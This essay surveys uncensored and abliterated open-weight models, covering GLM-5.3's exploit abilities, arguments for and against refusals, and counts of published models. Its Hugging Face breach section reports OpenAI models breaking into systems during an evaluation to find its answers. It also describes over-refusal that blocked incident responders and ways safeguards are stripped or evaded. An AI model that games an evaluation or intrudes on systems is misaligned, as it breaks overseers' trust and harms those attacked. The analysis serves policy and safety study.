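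Training datasets are so large that developers cannot be sure filtering has caught everything harmful. Filtering also seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. A plausible reason is that a model can write an insult with ordinary words, while developing a weapon requires specialised facts that appear in fewer places.

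Filtering also affects only what a model learned in training. If a user pastes a technical document into the conversation, the model can read it, summarise it and answer questions about it, even if the filter removed that document from the training data. A model connected to a search engine could find the document itself. A filtered model without refusals is therefore safest when the user doesn't know what material to give it.

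### Skills that filtering cannot remove

General skills are even harder to keep out of a model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of coding, which is among the most valuable things a model can do but is also useful for attacking computer systems. A developer who removed enough code from the training data to prevent the model from helping with attacks would also ruin its ability to do legitimate programming.

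In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic is a competitor that keeps its own models' weights private. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote a complete working exploit, code that takes advantage of a security flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). The flaws were already known and were in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had offered only to selected defenders because of such abilities, managed 56.

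Z.ai's own figures for the model are much higher. According to Baptista and Chen's report on its launch, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the benchmark behind the 12% figure, compared with 78.0% for the later Mythos 5. The companies evidently ran or scored the test differently. Anthropic's count of complete exploits is easier to interpret.

On a second test of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of open-source programs, Vonk reports 4% for GLM-5.3 and 6% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored zero. Anthropic saw this as crossing a threshold, but so few successes are weak evidence for that. A longer trial is more persuasive. A researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision, and it found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

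*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the gap is wide.

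Better safeguards against clever prompts would not have closed the gap for long. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist such prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well the model resists prompts. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

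Filtering the training data would not have helped much either. Z.ai could have left out descriptions of past attacks, but finding a flaw and checking that it is real takes the same skills as ordinary debugging. Defenders need those skills too, and Fasano and colleagues expect some of them to use GLM-5.3 to secure their own systems.

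## Why users remove refusals, and what surveys of published models show

People who make uncensored models have given much the same reasons since 2023. Hartford listed four of them in *Uncensored Models*, all concerning models that people run themselves. Hartford conceded that public chatbots should resist dangerous questions and that safety training protects the companies behind them from legal and political trouble.

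### No single culture

Hartford first argues that American popular culture isn't the only culture, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserve their own models. This is persuasive against refusals that mainly serve one government or company, such as a Chinese model's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. It is much less persuasive against refusals to write ransomware, because people in most cultures would accept those refusals. A model built for devout Christians or Muslims would probably also decline some requests that ChatGPT accepts, so the argument supports many models with different limits rather than a single model without limits.

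Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a program released in late 2025 that automates abliteration, bases the case against refusals on power rather than culture. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, Weidmann objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and warns that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that "will lock in power structures forever".

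A few companies make these decisions for a very large number of people, so the concern is serious. But abliteration addresses only a small part of it, because those companies also have stronger models and far more computing power than any hobbyist.

### Fiction, role-play and curiosity

Hartford's second argument is that refusals block legitimate uses. Many chat models won't help write novels like those *Game of Thrones* is based on, in which characters rape, torture and murder. Hartford also defends erotic role-play, which is legal, and curiosity about how a bomb works, which is different from building one.

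Members of r/LocalLLaMA expressed similar views in the posts that Lee and colleagues read closely. They called commercial safety filters "paternalistic" and compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, and defended the role-play as a safer alternative to conventional pornography. One reader of Hartford's essay wrote "we know you just wanna erp" (erotic role-play), and thought the loftier arguments were a cover for that.

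But some role-play is harmful. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users that ran two Dolphin models under other names. Because the models rarely refused, the service had to rely on its own rules to block prompts involving child sexual abuse, and some users reworded their prompts to get around them.

On curiosity, Weidmann compares AI models to search engines, saying in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine". But Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism research centre NCITE, told NPR that he had seen abliterated models cheerfully praise the idea of making a bomb, which a search engine would not do. Hunter worried about the effect on someone with no other company, though he was describing the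 models' replies, not a known case in which they had pushed a user towards violence.

Developers can also address over-refusal by adjusting how and how often a model declines, rather than removing every refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports how nine models responded to requests with no stated motive, a harmless one or a malicious one. Some responses fell between refusal and compliance. GPT-4 models refused outright most often, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to steer the user towards something else.

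A novelist can fairly reply that companies don't have to make those adjustments, while anyone can edit an open-weight model today. But developers can't rely on stated motives, because someone planning a crime can also claim to be writing a novel.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, over-refusal hindered people responding to an emergency. Hugging Face, the site where developers and hobbyists publish most open-weight models, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that its own models had done this during an evaluation. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models were looking for the evaluation's answers.

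The security team first tried to use Claude Opus and Fable to read a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log contained live attack code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says such guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so the stolen credentials in the log did not have to leave the company. It finished in hours work that would usually take days.

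After the breach, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Forlini notes that Delangue's business depends on open models. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that the breach proved open weights make defence easier, but accepted that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts.

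The breach is good evidence that false refusals can be harmful. It is weaker evidence for abliteration, because the team needed a model they could run themselves and that would read attack code, and Z.ai's ordinary release of GLM-5.2 met both needs with its safety training intact. Abliteration could not have helped with the hosted models, since it requires access to the weights. The providers could have helped by approving security teams in advance, much as Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

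A security team's open-weight model could also refuse its requests. In *LLMs and refusals*, a July 2024 post to a security mailing list, Dave Aitel argued that real work needs a model that "doesn't refuse tasks because it doesn't like what it's reading". An abliterated copy would be useful to a team whose model refuses. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward worries about how freely such models circulate, but accepts that they help professionals investigate flaws.

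### Ownership

"It's my computer, it should do what I want," Hartford writes in the third argument. He compares it to a toaster, a car and a knife, which do what their owners want, and says whoever uses them is responsible for the result.

This is a strong argument for letting people alter their own copy of a model, but it doesn't justify publishing the altered copy, because that affects people who never agreed to the risk. Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this was very different from distributing such models on a mass scale. According to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of these models don't outweigh the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release.

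Lee and colleagues found that forum members saw little point in restricting models to stop bad actors, who they believed would exist regardless. Members also expected a ban to create a black market. They trusted files from established sites, and one member was much less willing to trust "a random torrent".

The reply is convincing for a well-funded attacker, who could easily afford to remove a model's safeguards, but less so for someone with no technical skill and a passing impulse to do harm, who may act on it only if a finished model is easy to download.

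### Adding other values

Hartford's fourth argument is that people can only build their own values into a chat model that starts without any. A base model would also work, but each group would have to train it to hold a conversation, which a filtered chat model can already do.

That makes such a model convenient, but not necessary, since developers can also retrain a finished chat model, as Dolphin's now do.

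Andrew Arditi, whose experiments led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker "I honestly feel a bit torn". He reportedly wants researchers to seek a middle way between models that developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions, so that people can customise a model without removing all its safeguards. This would give the Christians and Muslims whom Hartford mentions most of what they want. But somebody would still have to decide which safeguards stay, and Weidmann objects to that power.

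### Counting the models

The most detailed count of published models is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched Hugging Face by keyword and collected everything that 15 prolific producers had published. It then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results and discard about 30% as irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 redistributions, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Redistributions are copies of someone else's model, usually compressed to run on ordinary computers.

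Heretic had a large effect on these numbers. Producers published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. Heretic users were also more likely than people who fine-tuned to publish a second model.

Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. 10a Labs traced 54% of the originals from early 2026 to it. If that share held throughout, about 155 models a month were not traced to it, still well above 89. Some of those may be unlabelled Heretic models, however, since 21% of all originals don't show how they were made.

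The increase also seems to weaken the forum's claim that restrictions are pointless. Hobbyists had known about abliteration since 2024, but hundreds of them published their first uncensored model only after a program could do the work, so the effort required does seem to deter people. It is unknown whether it deters criminals as much as hobbyists.

Two earlier surveys counted different things. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay". Lin and colleagues started with models and datasets of known type and trained software to classify others by their descriptions and the models they came from.

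| Survey | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 12,360 repositories | 3,471 originals; the rest are copies, merges and datasets |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 repositories | Anything matching the keywords, including role-play models |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 models | 8,647 compressed copies, and some models that never had safety training |

The last entry matters most for claims about popularity, because Lin and colleagues count any model without adequate safeguards as uncensored, whether or not someone removed them. Their most downloaded "uncensored" model, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model. Seven general-purpose releases, including GPT-J and three from Mistral, account for about 73 million of the roughly 179 million downloads in the survey. Most people who downloaded those were probably not looking for an uncensored model.

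Models that hobbyists altered to remove refusals generally do comply with more unsafe requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them, and they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Lin and colleagues tested 12 abliterated models and the models they came from, and found that abliteration raised compliance from 12.5% to 68.0%. However, they identified refusals by stock phrases, which can overstate compliance.

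### From models to use and harm

These totals don't measure how many people use uncensored models. One model can appear in a dozen repositories, and many repositories may have no users. Download counts are not much better, as Sokhansanj explains. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and somebody who runs a model on a newly rented computer each day may download it every time. A single download can also supply a website with thousands of visitors.

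Applications show more clearly what people do with the models. On GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Dolphin models powered 30% of all the applications, largely because Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, offers them in its catalogue. Developers began building these applications at a faster rate in mid-2025, months before Heretic came out, so ease of installation may matter more to them than a wide choice of models.

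10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as malicious by design and the other 75% as ambiguous. It classed none as harmless, not even the document tools. The malicious category covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could also describe a horror-story generator. GPT-5 classified the applications in a single pass, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments. The survey also covers only public repositories, so it misses private projects, where careful criminals would presumably work.

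Lin and colleagues reached a very different figure. Two security professionals read 1,045 GitHub repositories and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged most benign and 14, or 6%, malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling labelled "not safe for work", a category Lin and colleagues always count as malicious. One, HitlerGPT, imitates Hitler's way of speaking.

The two surveys cover different periods and used different searches, so the share of malicious applications may have risen. But their definitions differ so much that neither percentage can be used as a rate of harm. The applications also tend to be small. Those in the 10a Labs survey averaged about seven stars each on GitHub, where users star a project to bookmark it.

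Direct evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal, because people run the models on their own computers, where nobody can monitor them. WYSU mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Such cases show that some people with bad intentions know about these models, but not how many such people there are or whether the models gave them anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

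### Why deleting one model changes little

The originals in the 10a Labs survey have an average of 2.4 redistributed copies each, but 192 models from one producer account for about 1,800 of the copies. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies stay up under other accounts, and anyone who has downloaded one can upload it again. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models in their survey had also spread to other platforms. Compression did little to restore refusals in the models they tested, which complied with 72% of harmful requests before compression and 68% after.

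Removing the accounts that make the copies would have more effect, because three of them published 52% of all redistributions. But uncensored models make up just 6% of one account's collection of more than 26,000, so closing that account would mostly remove ordinary models. Another of the three, which had published 936 redistributions, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs reports that copies made from those redistributions are still in circulation.

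### What platforms and companies do

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Abliteration alone doesn't clearly break that rule, since someone may remove refusals so that they can use the model to write fiction. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

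In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as abliterated for offensive cyber operations. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same developer stayed up, behind a page of conditions that users must accept. Models from other developers that advertised offensive uses also stayed up, including one whose makers said they had tested it on producing ransomware. The company didn't answer questions about the difference in treatment.

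Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Hugging Face acts only when users report a model, which would explain the inconsistency. A stricter rule about advertising would be easy to enforce, but developers could get around it by renaming their models. A rule against all abliterated models would be harder to evade and would also affect the novelists and security teams. Weidmann told NPR of work to keep Heretic available if platforms start removing abliterated models. GitHub has listed the original Heretic repository as archived since late November 2026.

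Some companies sell access to uncensored models. Venice.ai, which offers 144 models, commissioned Dolphin's creator to make one from a Mistral model, using fine-tuning and a method related to abliteration. Venice reports that this model refuses 2.2% of requests. According to 10a Labs, Venice also sells access to a model that someone edited with Heretic.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a customer's account. Venice gave up that control over the commissioned model by letting people download it, and hobbyists have since published 73 redistributions. On GitHub, 77 projects use either that model or Venice's service, and at least one of them imitates WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals.
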